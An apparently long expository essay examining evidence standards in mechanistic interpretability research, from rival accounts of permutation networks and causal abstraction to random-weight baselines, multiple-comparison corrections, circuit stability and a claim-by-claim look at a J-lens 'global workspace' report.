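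Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to every permutation a, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. They call such an assignment a *representation*. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
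2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix for undoing c, and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, the *trace*, is largest when c is the right answer.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. In their account, most neurons detect a property of the result, such as whether the card from place 5 ends up in place 1. The permutations that share such a property form a *coset*.

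A neuron can check this fact by subtraction. Suppose the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron starts with the value of the place whose card the second permutation moves to place 1, then subtracts the value of the place where the first permutation puts card 5. If both are place 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0, and card 5 ends up in place 1. If the second permutation keeps the card in place 1 there, the result is 4 − 2 = 2. The neuron is then active, and the network lowers the scores of all answers that have card 5 in place 1. A negative result also means that card 5 is elsewhere, but the neuron outputs zero, so other neurons have to cover those cases.

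### What both accounts explained

Chughtai and colleagues' first piece of evidence was that the network's scores followed the traces. In the network they studied most closely, the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. One representation only records whether a permutation is odd or even, and the two accounts differ little about it. For the other, the trace is one less than the number of cards that c puts in the right place. A network that counts shared facts of the form "card 5 is in place 1" would count the same cards, so it would rank the answers in the same order without multiplying any matrices.

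The second piece of evidence was that the same two representations explained nearly all the variance in the input weights. Stander and colleagues found this too, but showed that neurons whose values depend only on cosets would also produce it. Ablations didn't distinguish between the two explanations either. When Chughtai and colleagues deleted the directions for the main representation of ρ(ab), the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't follow cosets, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. Each group had shown that the parts of the network in its explanation were important, but both explanations involved mostly the same parts.

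The evidence for the multiplication itself was more disputed. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden layer almost exactly, while Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond the odd-or-even case. These findings are compatible because the network could have obtained the product without multiplying two matrices. If ρ(ab) is in the hidden layer and deleting it ruins the output, that shows only that the network has the product and uses it.

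### What separated them

Stander and colleagues pointed to several observations that the matrix account doesn't predict. A neuron's response to one of the permutations could take 120 different values, but most neurons had only a few, one for each coset. Neurons for the same coset also had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, while neurons for closely related cosets had a correlation of about zero. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this difference when both sets of neurons use the same representation.

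Stander and colleagues also changed the network in ways that should either harm its performance or leave it intact if the coset account is right. For example, under that account, all that matters about a neuron's result is whether it is zero, so replacing the hidden layer's activation function with the absolute value should do no harm. The replacement lowered the loss, which they considered strange and specific to cosets.

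Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these changes on networks that add numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets that a network could use. All the effects still went in the same direction:

| Change to the network | Accuracy with permutations (%) | Accuracy with 53-hour clock (%) |
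|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 99.55 |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1 | 3.85 |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse both signs | 100 | 99.69 |
| Use absolute values in the hidden layer | 100 | 99.88 |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88 | 49.80 |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98 | 83.17 |

The result with absolute values has a simple explanation that doesn't depend on cosets. The hidden layer computes (x + |x|)/2, and in these networks the contributions from the x part cancel out. Switching to |x| therefore roughly doubles the hidden layer's contribution to the scores, which makes an already accurate network more confident. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results were only weak evidence for it. The observations about the neurons' values and output weights distinguished the accounts better.

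### The attempt to unify them

Wu and colleagues found that the neurons had both of the properties that the earlier papers described. They used particular representations, and their values depended on cosets. What neither paper had specified was how the neurons work together. For the most common circuit in the five-card networks, the new account amounts to a penalty for each possible answer c:

penalty(c) = Σ max(0, v(needed place) − v(actual place))

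The sum runs over the five cards, and v is the value of a place, as in the earlier example. The actual place is where the first permutation puts the card. The needed place is where the card must be for the second permutation to move it to its place in c. For the right answer, the two places are the same for every card, so the penalty is zero. For a wrong answer, some of them differ, but the differences in value add up to zero over the five cards, so at least one difference is positive, which makes the penalty positive. The network needs at least 25 neurons for this, one for each combination of a card and a final place.

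This account also explains why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because the two seemed equally complex. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first representation and 100 for the second.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a proof of the network's accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the wrong ones. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must be right. The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking all 14,400 pairs of permutations directly. If an explanation leaves out something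 important, the proof either fails or takes as long as checking every pair.

The new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half, and many of those lacked the proposed structure. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. The coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for all 100, because it left too many of the weights unspecified. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, since they had to translate an informal explanation into a program and their translation may have been too pessimistic.

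A tight guarantee is better evidence than a high ablation score, because it shows that the explanation captures enough of the weights to determine the output. It doesn't prove that the explanation is the only one that fits, since another might lead to an equally short proof.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) attributes this dispute to inconsistent methods and cites it as a reason to audit interpretability research. But both groups had used the same task and architecture. The larger problem seems to be that each group had described part of the network correctly but presented it as the whole algorithm.

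### Many circuits

In the permutation networks, the rival explanations turned out to be partial descriptions of one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for complete explanations that compete with each other. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation and check which ones met the field's usual criteria. In all cases, more than one explanation met them. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

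Several circuits can reproduce a network's answers equally well. In an invented example, a network has three hidden neurons, each active only when the same two input bits differ, and it answers "yes" if at least one neuron is active. Any one neuron, any pair, or all three can reproduce the network's answers, so there are seven perfectly faithful circuits. Requiring a circuit to have no superfluous parts still leaves three, each a single neuron.

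A neuron's inputs and outputs can also fit more than one interpretation. A neuron that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 means true. If 0 means true, the same neuron computes "or", because its output is 0 whenever at least one input is 0.

Nobody can run such a search on a language model. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of them, the number in the circuit for indirect object identification. We can't infer from the results for tiny networks how many rival explanations that circuit has, but those results do show that an explanation can meet the usual criteria without being the only one that does.

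### Causal abstraction

Instead of finding a circuit and then interpreting it, researchers can start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. *Causal abstraction* makes precise what it means to find it there. An alignment map specifies which part of the network's activations corresponds to each variable in the algorithm. The researcher then tests the map with *interchange interventions*:

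1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. In the algorithm, replace a variable's value for the base input with its value for the source input, and calculate the output.
3. In the network, replace the corresponding part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation.
4. Check whether the two outputs match.

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of input pairs for which replacing an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from the other produces the output predicted by the proposed explanation. MIB used this kind of test for the carried digit of a sum.

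Even 100% accuracy can be compatible with several algorithms. Suppose a network stores three numbers as h = (a, b, c) and adds them all in one step. A different algorithm would first compute a + b and then add c. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 6, 8). Under the two-step algorithm, replacing the base's a + b with the source's should give 10 + 3 = 13. Patching the network along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) adds 3.5 to each of the first two numbers, which gives (4.5, 5.5, 3). These add up to 13, as predicted.

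In a rival algorithm, the network first computes b + c. This algorithm predicts 1 + 14 = 15, and patching along (0, 1/√2, 1/√2) gives 15. Both algorithms have perfect accuracy on every pair of inputs, although the network never adds two of the numbers before the third. The location isn't unique either, because replacing the first two numbers outright works as well as patching along the first direction.

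Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms were causally aligned with the same network, and that one algorithm could be aligned with different subspaces.

### When any algorithm fits

The alignment maps in this example are linear, as they are in most interpretability papers, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted, under assumptions they consider reasonable. A perfect match would then provide no information about the network.

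A lookup table is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose a network receives a number from 0 to 3, stores it unchanged, and reports whether it is odd. Someone claims that it uses a stranger algorithm. It first computes V, which is 1 if the number is at least 2, and W, which is 1 if the number is 1 or 2. It then answers "odd" if V and W differ. This algorithm gives the right answer for all four numbers. The alignment map is the following table:

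| Stored number | V | W | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Even |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Odd |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Even |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Odd |

If the base is 1 and the source is 2, swapping V gives the algorithm V = 1 and W = 1, so it predicts "even". To make the same swap in the network, the researcher looks up which stored number has these values, finds 2, and inserts it. The network answers "even". Each of the 16 possible pairs of inputs works the same way, so the accuracy is 100%, even though the map contains the whole algorithm and the network computes neither V nor W.

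As with powerful probes, testing on new inputs shows when a map has only memorised a table, but not when it has learned to compute V and W itself.

Allowing only linear maps rules out the lookup table, because W is not a linear function of the stored number. Researchers justify this restriction with the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models encode features as directions in their activations. But if the hypothesis is wrong for some feature, a linear map will miss a variable that the network does use. Sutter and colleagues argue that once researchers allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Linear maps can still mislead. The sum a + b + c had two perfect linear alignments, and the search for a direction in GPT-2's MLP succeeded even when the MLP's weights were random.

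Another remedy is to restrict the data. Joshi and colleagues describe autoencoders trained on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under stated assumptions, these autoencoders provably recover the concepts that differ, except for their order and scale. The guarantee covers only concepts that change separately in the data, so the method can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. This assumption is easier to check than linearity, because a researcher can look for pairs in which sentiment changes but topic doesn't.

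### Is there one right set of features?

The phrase "the model's features" suggests that a sparse autoencoder finds a fixed list of parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing autoencoders of different sizes. If there were one complete list of basic features, a large enough autoencoder should find them all, and a larger one should find no new ones.

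Lin and Liu first used *stitching*, in which they inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one trained on the same model. If an inserted feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller autoencoder was missing information. They report that about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were absent from the smaller one.

This result alone could mean that the smaller autoencoder had too few features. The second method tested whether the larger autoencoder's features could be broken down further. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the directions of those features, and it often broke them down into combinations of features like those in a smaller autoencoder. A larger autoencoder therefore adds some information and also recombines information that the smaller one already had.

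An autoencoder's size can change the features it learns. In an invented example, a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction of length 1, all at right angles. An autoencoder with six features can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two features, with a total activation of 2. An autoencoder with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates one feature, at √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstruct every object perfectly, but the penalty on activation is lower for the combination features, so training favours them even though "blue" and "square" are simpler.

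Lin and Liu go too far in concluding that, without a canonical set of features, the choice of features is arbitrary and attributing behaviour to individual ones is unjustified. The nine-feature autoencoder learned combinations because of its size and training objective, so its choice of features wasn't arbitrary. And if amplifying a "blue square" feature makes a model write about blue squares, it has this effect whether or not the feature breaks down further. The result does undermine the claim that the feature is one of the model's basic units, or that a list of features is complete.

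### When uniqueness matters

Some researchers think interpretability doesn't need unique explanations. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers who aren't looking for basic units should choose the autoencoder size that suits their task. Joshi and colleagues describe a wider shift towards *pragmatic interpretability*, in which researchers judge work by measurable results instead of asking for the true account of the model's internals. On this view, it isn't a problem if two circuits both fit, because they can serve different purposes.

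Relying on one of several explanations that fit is reasonable when the differences between them don't matter for the user's purpose. If a network has three identical neurons, each enough to make it answer "yes", monitoring any one of them will show when that answer is coming. But removing one won't prevent the answer, because the other two still work. A report could accurately call one of these neurons "a circuit" for the answer, but calling it "the circuit" would be misleading.

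The permutation networks show that what an explanation needs to specify can also depend on the question. Either of the two original accounts predicts the right answer to every problem the networks solve. But neither explained which representation a newly trained network would tend to use, and the account that explained this had to specify how the neurons work together.

Rival explanations that agree on every prompt in a study may disagree on other prompts. For example, two features might detect lies equally well in English conversations, although one responds to the lie and the other to a phrase that often comes with it. Anyone who uses one of these features to detect lies in French conversations is in effect assuming that it responds to the lie, even if the original study had no reason to choose between the explanations.

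## Could chance or the choice of prompts explain the result?

The competing accounts of the permutation networks all described something the networks had learned. But some findings might have appeared even if the same analysis had been run on a network that had learned nothing, or might not have appeared with different prompts.

### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations shown. The analysis had tested a large number of small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

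Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks produces similar findings. They gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

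The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because the dead brain had no information about the photographs, while a random network's activations still depend on the text. Each word has its own random vector, so a sentence's average activation partly reflects which words it contains, and a probe can learn that "terrible" usually means a bad review. The probe's success shows that sentiment is decodable, but not that BERT learned about sentiment in training.

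To prevent this mistake, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on B copies of the network with different random weights and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network therefore has to outperform all 20 to pass at the 5% level, because a single random network that does as well raises p to 0.095.

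They tried this test on three probes. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For part of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from them. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Here the random networks kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers after them had random weights. The trained model's final layers still did better than these networks, which suggests that those layers add geographical information beyond what the word vectors contain.

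Méloux and colleagues call removing such artefacts "a very low bar". Beating a random network shows that training affected the score, which is much less than most reports claim.

### Labels for random features

Sparse autoencoders can pass a common quality test on networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size.

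For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a label based on texts that activated the feature. It was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used the label to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature. In many settings, especially the larger models, scores on this task were similar for trained and random networks. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower.

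As a control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that random networks do well because a token such as "Tuesday" enters as the same vector every time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that is active on it. The label "the word Tuesday" then predicts the feature's activity very well, although the network's random weights encode nothing about days.

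To look for a difference that the scores miss, they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token i. A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In random networks, most features responded to one token or a few. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features there respond to more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Their result is that a high average label score can't show whether the features are learned concepts or single words.

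### What random weights control for

A random network keeps the text, the architecture and the analysis method, and removes what the network learned. Other comparisons remove other things:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The method finds patterns in noise |
| Random weights | The text and the architecture are enough to produce the result |
| Random components of the trained network | Any set of this size would do as well |
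| New prompts | The result depends on the prompts that the researcher used to find it |

Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem with the sentiment probe on random BERT, because the words in a review do predict its sentiment.

The choice of random network also matters. Random networks with weights of a realistic size resembled the trained models more closely than the untrained Pythia models did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. A researcher who compared a trained model only with its untrained version might therefore attribute too much to learning.

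Random weights are also a poor comparison for tests that need a competent model. One standard measure replaces activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and checks how much of the model's performance survives, but a random network performs badly with or without the replacement. A random network also can't complete the sentences about Mary and John, so it has no behaviour for a circuit to explain. For circuits, comparing the chosen components with others in the same trained model is usually more informative.

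### Seven heads by chance

Suppose a researcher tests whether each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads affects politeness, and counts a head if its p-value is below 5%. If none of the heads has any effect, the expected number that pass is

144 × 0.05 = 7.2

If a researcher tests 144 attention heads for a role in politeness at the 5% significance level, and none has one, about seven will pass by chance on average. If the tests are independent, the probability that no head passes is 0.95¹⁴⁴, or about 0.06%. The researcher could then publish a diagram of seven "politeness heads" when the result is only chance.

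Choosing the strongest head makes its effect look larger than it is. If every true effect is zero and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, the largest of 144 measured effects will be about 2.6 on average. On new prompts, the same head's measured effect will average zero.

The simplest correction, called *Bonferroni*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each head then has to reach p < 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. This strict threshold can miss heads with real but small effects. A less strict approach limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. If 30 heads pass at the 5% level, about seven of them, or roughly a quarter, would be expected to pass by chance. The researcher can tighten the threshold until that share is acceptable.

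Corrections can require larger experiments. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, so correcting for a test on each layer lowers the 5% threshold to about 0.42%. The test against random networks can't produce a p-value that low with only 20 networks. It would need at least 239.

Another remedy is to choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. A head that looked important in the first set only because of errors then has no advantage in the second. The researcher also has to choose the metric and the threshold beforehand. Three metrics, four kinds of ablation and two sets of prompts allow 24 analyses. If these were independent and there was no real effect, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 71%. Analyses of the same model overlap, so the real figure is lower, but a reader who sees only the best result can't work out how much lower.

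A figure with the five clearest features out of 10,000 shows that five clear features exist, but is little evidence about the other 9,995. Even a small random sample is more useful. If 15 of 20 randomly chosen features fit their labels, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all 10,000 that fit is about 51% to 91%.

### Random sets of the same size

A high score is less impressive if a random selection gets one too. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) tested simplified versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Each version reduced one hidden layer from 512 neurons to 256, either by removing neurons or by merging them. Asiaee then replaced some of the remaining neurons' values with values from another image, made the corresponding change in the full network, and checked whether both networks named the same digit.

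| How the 256 were chosen | Agreement with 10% of values replaced (%) | Agreement with 50% replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons whose activity varies most | 99.0 | 68.9 |
| Merged neurons | 98.4 | 55.9 |
| Random neurons | 95.4 | 52.1 |

With 10% of the values replaced, even a randomly selected half of the layer clearly passes a threshold of 90%, so a report that said only "our simplified network is over 90% faithful" would not show that its neurons were better than a random choice. With 50% replaced, none of the versions comes close to the threshold. The score therefore depends on the kind of test as well as the simplified network, and it supports the choice of neurons only to the extent that it exceeds the random selection's score.

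### Looking at the results early

Researchers often check an experiment while it is running and stop when the result looks convincing. This invalidates ordinary p-values. Suppose there is no effect, and a researcher runs a standard 5% test after each of ten equal batches of data, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive is then about 19%.

Asiaee's method avoids this by using a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value at every step. A simple version gives each look part of the 5% allowance for error. The nth look gets

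0.05 × 6 / (π²n²)

which is about 3.0% for the first look and 0.8% for the second. The shares add up to 5% however often the researcher looks. The cost is a wider interval. For a score between 0 and 1 and 2,000 prompts, a comparable interval for a single look is the average plus or minus 0.030, while this one is plus or minus 0.070.

A second version is much narrower when the results vary little. Imagine someone who doubts that a circuit's average score is as high as 0.9. A sceptical reader can test the value 0.9 by betting against it, starting with one pound. After each prompt, the money is multiplied by

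1 + λ(score − 0.9)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the result is known. If the true average is 0.9, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 pounds is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20 pounds, the reader can reject 0.9 at the 5% level, no matter how often anyone looked. Suppose every prompt scores 0.97 and λ is 0.5. The money then grows by 3.5% per prompt and passes 20 pounds after 88 prompts.

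This approach also needs relatively few extra prompts to correct for many comparisons. For 144 heads, the target rises from 20 pounds to 2,880, and reaching it takes 232 prompts per head instead of 88.

Asiaee applied both versions to circuits for the sentences about Mary and John. Restoring the normal activations of 13 heads in a corrupted prompt recovered 97.2% of the logit difference on average. The betting method needed 102 prompts to establish a recovery of at least 90% and 357 to establish at least 95%. The simpler method needed 1,875 prompts for 90% and couldn't establish 95% with 2,000. In simulations with repeated checking, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as they should.

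The guarantee covers the average score on prompts drawn in the same way, and the score doesn't reflect some failures. Asiaee counted any recovery above 100% as exactly 100%, so a patch that made the model far too confident on some prompts would lose no points. Three name mover heads alone recovered 96.4%, but their restored activations already include the work of earlier heads, so this doesn't mean that the three heads do nearly all of the computation. As Asiaee points out, the method estimates a causal quantity reliably but can't show that the researcher chose the right quantity.

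### Finding the same circuit twice

The list of a circuit's components can be imprecise even when its faithfulness is measured precisely. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the list changes when researchers repeat the search. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and three tasks: the sentences about Mary and John, verb agreement, and choosing a later year. The search methods estimate each edge's effect from gradients, average the estimates over the prompts, and keep the most important edges.

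They compared circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54.

They first drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts at random, allowing repeats. This method, called *bootstrapping*, imitates the variation between samples. The average index was 0.561, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The index was 0.790 when they generated new prompts instead, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts.

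Méloux and colleagues take the higher values as a sign that the general mechanism survives changes of wording better than the individual edges survive resampling. That may be right, but the averages aren't fully comparable because the researchers didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. Bootstrapping is also supposed to imitate new data, yet oddly it changed the circuits more than new data did. This may be partly because repeated prompts leave each bootstrapped dataset with fewer distinct examples.

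They also calculated edge effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, without the gradient approximation. An edge's effect varied between prompts by about half its average, and with one common approximation it often varied by more than its average. Averaging over many prompts can still give a precise estimate. If an edge's effect has a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.155, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.016. But suppose the method keeps 20 edges, and the twentieth has a true average of 0.31 while the twenty-first has 0.30. With errors of this size, the two would swap places in about a third of repeats. Much of the instability could come from edges near the cut-off, and a circuit's core might be more stable than its index suggests. Méloux and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't measure it.

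Changing the settings had larger effects. For the task with years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the same method found circuits of 10 and 28 edges, with only three edges in common. Their answers differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively, so the error rates give almost no reason to prefer one circuit to the other.

The lowest overlap, 0.071, is weaker evidence. It comes from two circuits for the sentences about Mary and John, one with nine edges and one with six, that shared a single edge. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on more than two-thirds of prompts. Two poor circuits would be expected to differ, so their low overlap is little evidence of how much two good ones would.

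Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrapped datasets as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. A typical circuit in their study doesn't meet that standard. They tested only one family of search methods, but any method that averages noisy scores and then applies a cut-off has some version of this problem. Instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct, since more data or better estimates might reduce it.

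### Does it hold elsewhere?

Results that are stable on one kind of prompt can still fail on another. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained on sequences of brackets, such as "([]{})". The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open.

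They simplified the attention head that does this by keeping only the few directions along which its vectors varied most in the training data. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. This kind of simplification discards directions that hardly vary on familiar patterns, even though they may matter on new ones.

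Another simplification made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on new patterns. On deeper nesting than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified models could have predicted too many errors in one case and too few in the other. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between the original and simplified versions of larger models that had learned to complete Java code, when they tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were larger for predictions that depend on one precise piece of context, such as matching a bracket.

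Probes can fail in the same way. The probe for evaluation awareness did worse than chance on ordinary chats, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which sparse autoencoders and probes for grammar failed to carry over to new settings. Vectors that researchers add to a model have similar limits. For example, the effect of the antonym vectors depended on the language and format of the prompts used to make them.

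A large number of prompts doesn't solve this if they are too similar. Suppose 1,500 prompts come from 15 templates, with 100 from each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.2. The effective number of independent prompts is

1,500 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 72

Even 72 is too high a count for a claim about sentences in general, because the study contains only 15 kinds of sentence. A better test leaves out whole templates during the search and uses them only at the end. To support a claim about other topics or languages, the researcher has to leave out whole topics or languages in the same way.

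Claims about training need networks trained from different random seeds. Finding a mechanism in three out of three networks is weak evidence that training reliably produces it, because this would happen one time in eight even if only half of all seeds produced the mechanism. In the permutation networks, even the most detailed account fitted only about half of the trained networks, and a study of one successful network would have missed this.

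The finding that transformers contain induction heads has held up across models. These heads are defined by what they do with repeated sequences, so a researcher can apply the same test to any transformer without knowing where to look, as Yin and Steinhardt did in 12 models. The type of component generalises, although the heads' positions differ between models. The broader claim that these heads drive in-context learning has held up less well. For large models, the original evidence was mostly correlational, and Yin and Steinhardt's ablations later suggested that in-context learning on tasks with examples depends mainly on function-vector heads.

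## How does one large report fare claim by claim?

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a long report on its Claude language models. The report claims that a model has a small set of internal representations that it can talk about, hold in mind and reason with, while most of its processing goes on without them. It makes five claims about what these representations do and three about their structure, and sums them up as a "global workspace". The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

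The term *global workspace* comes from a theory in neuroscience. In that theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and people can report or reason about something once it enters a workspace that all these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for similar functions in language models. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

Anthropic invited three outside responses and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The first is by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues wrote the second for Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies possible consciousness in AI. For the third, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google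 DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights.

### The Jacobian lens

A model computes its logits by multiplying the activation after its last layer by a matrix, W_U. An older method, the *logit lens*, applies the same matrix to activations from earlier layers and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It works poorly on layers far from the last one because the direction that represents a word changes from layer to layer.

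The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, corrects for this change. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, it records how much each number in the final activation changes when a number in an earlier activation changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the average

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same token or a later one. The average, E, runs over these pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, they then calculate

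lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before its output. Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is a *J-lens vector*, a direction that belongs to one token in the vocabulary.

Suppose a small step along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in a prompt about webs, by 0.1 in one about gardens and by 0 in one about tax. The average increase is 0.2. The J-lens vector for "spider" points in the direction where this average is largest. Averaging over many prompts favours directions that make the model more likely to say a word in general over those that do so in only one context.

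Most of the experiments use *swaps*, in which the researchers measure how much of each of two J-lens vectors an activation contains, then exchange the amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. The formula for the lens concerns small changes and average effects, so it doesn't guarantee that a large swap will change a particular answer in the predicted way.

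This design's best feature is that Gurnee and colleagues chose the vectors for one property, their effect on the model's output, and then tested those same vectors for the others. If they had searched for new directions for each claim, they could have found something to support every claim even if the findings were unrelated. The vectors could also have failed the other tests. For example, the *tuned lens*, an existing method that learns to predict the model's output from each layer, tends to show the final answer too early and miss the steps that lead to it.

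### What counts as the J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its activations have dimensions, and combining enough J-lens vectors can typically reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as a smaller set, the activations that can be produced by combining at most k J-lens vectors with no negative weights. They call the choice of k somewhat arbitrary. They used 16 vectors to split up concepts in one experiment and 25 in another, and removed the 10 most active vectors in their ablations. A larger k puts more of an activation inside the J-space, so a result like "7% of this concept is in the J-space" depends partly on k.

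The lens can also name only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. Gurnee and colleagues describe an extension to longer phrases, but most of their results use single tokens. The vocabulary can affect what a researcher finds. Qwen has many Chinese tokens, and Nanda found several that mean roughly "what does this mean?" near the top of the lens's output on ambiguous sentences. He suspects that models with English vocabularies have similar concepts that the lens can't name.

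Butlin and colleagues distinguish the J-space from the representations the model actually uses, which the J-space may only approximate. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes negative results hard to interpret. If a swap has no effect, the model may not use the concept, or the J-lens vector may be a poor match for it.

### Can the model report it?

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This result is mainly a check that the method works, since the vectors were chosen for their effect on the output.

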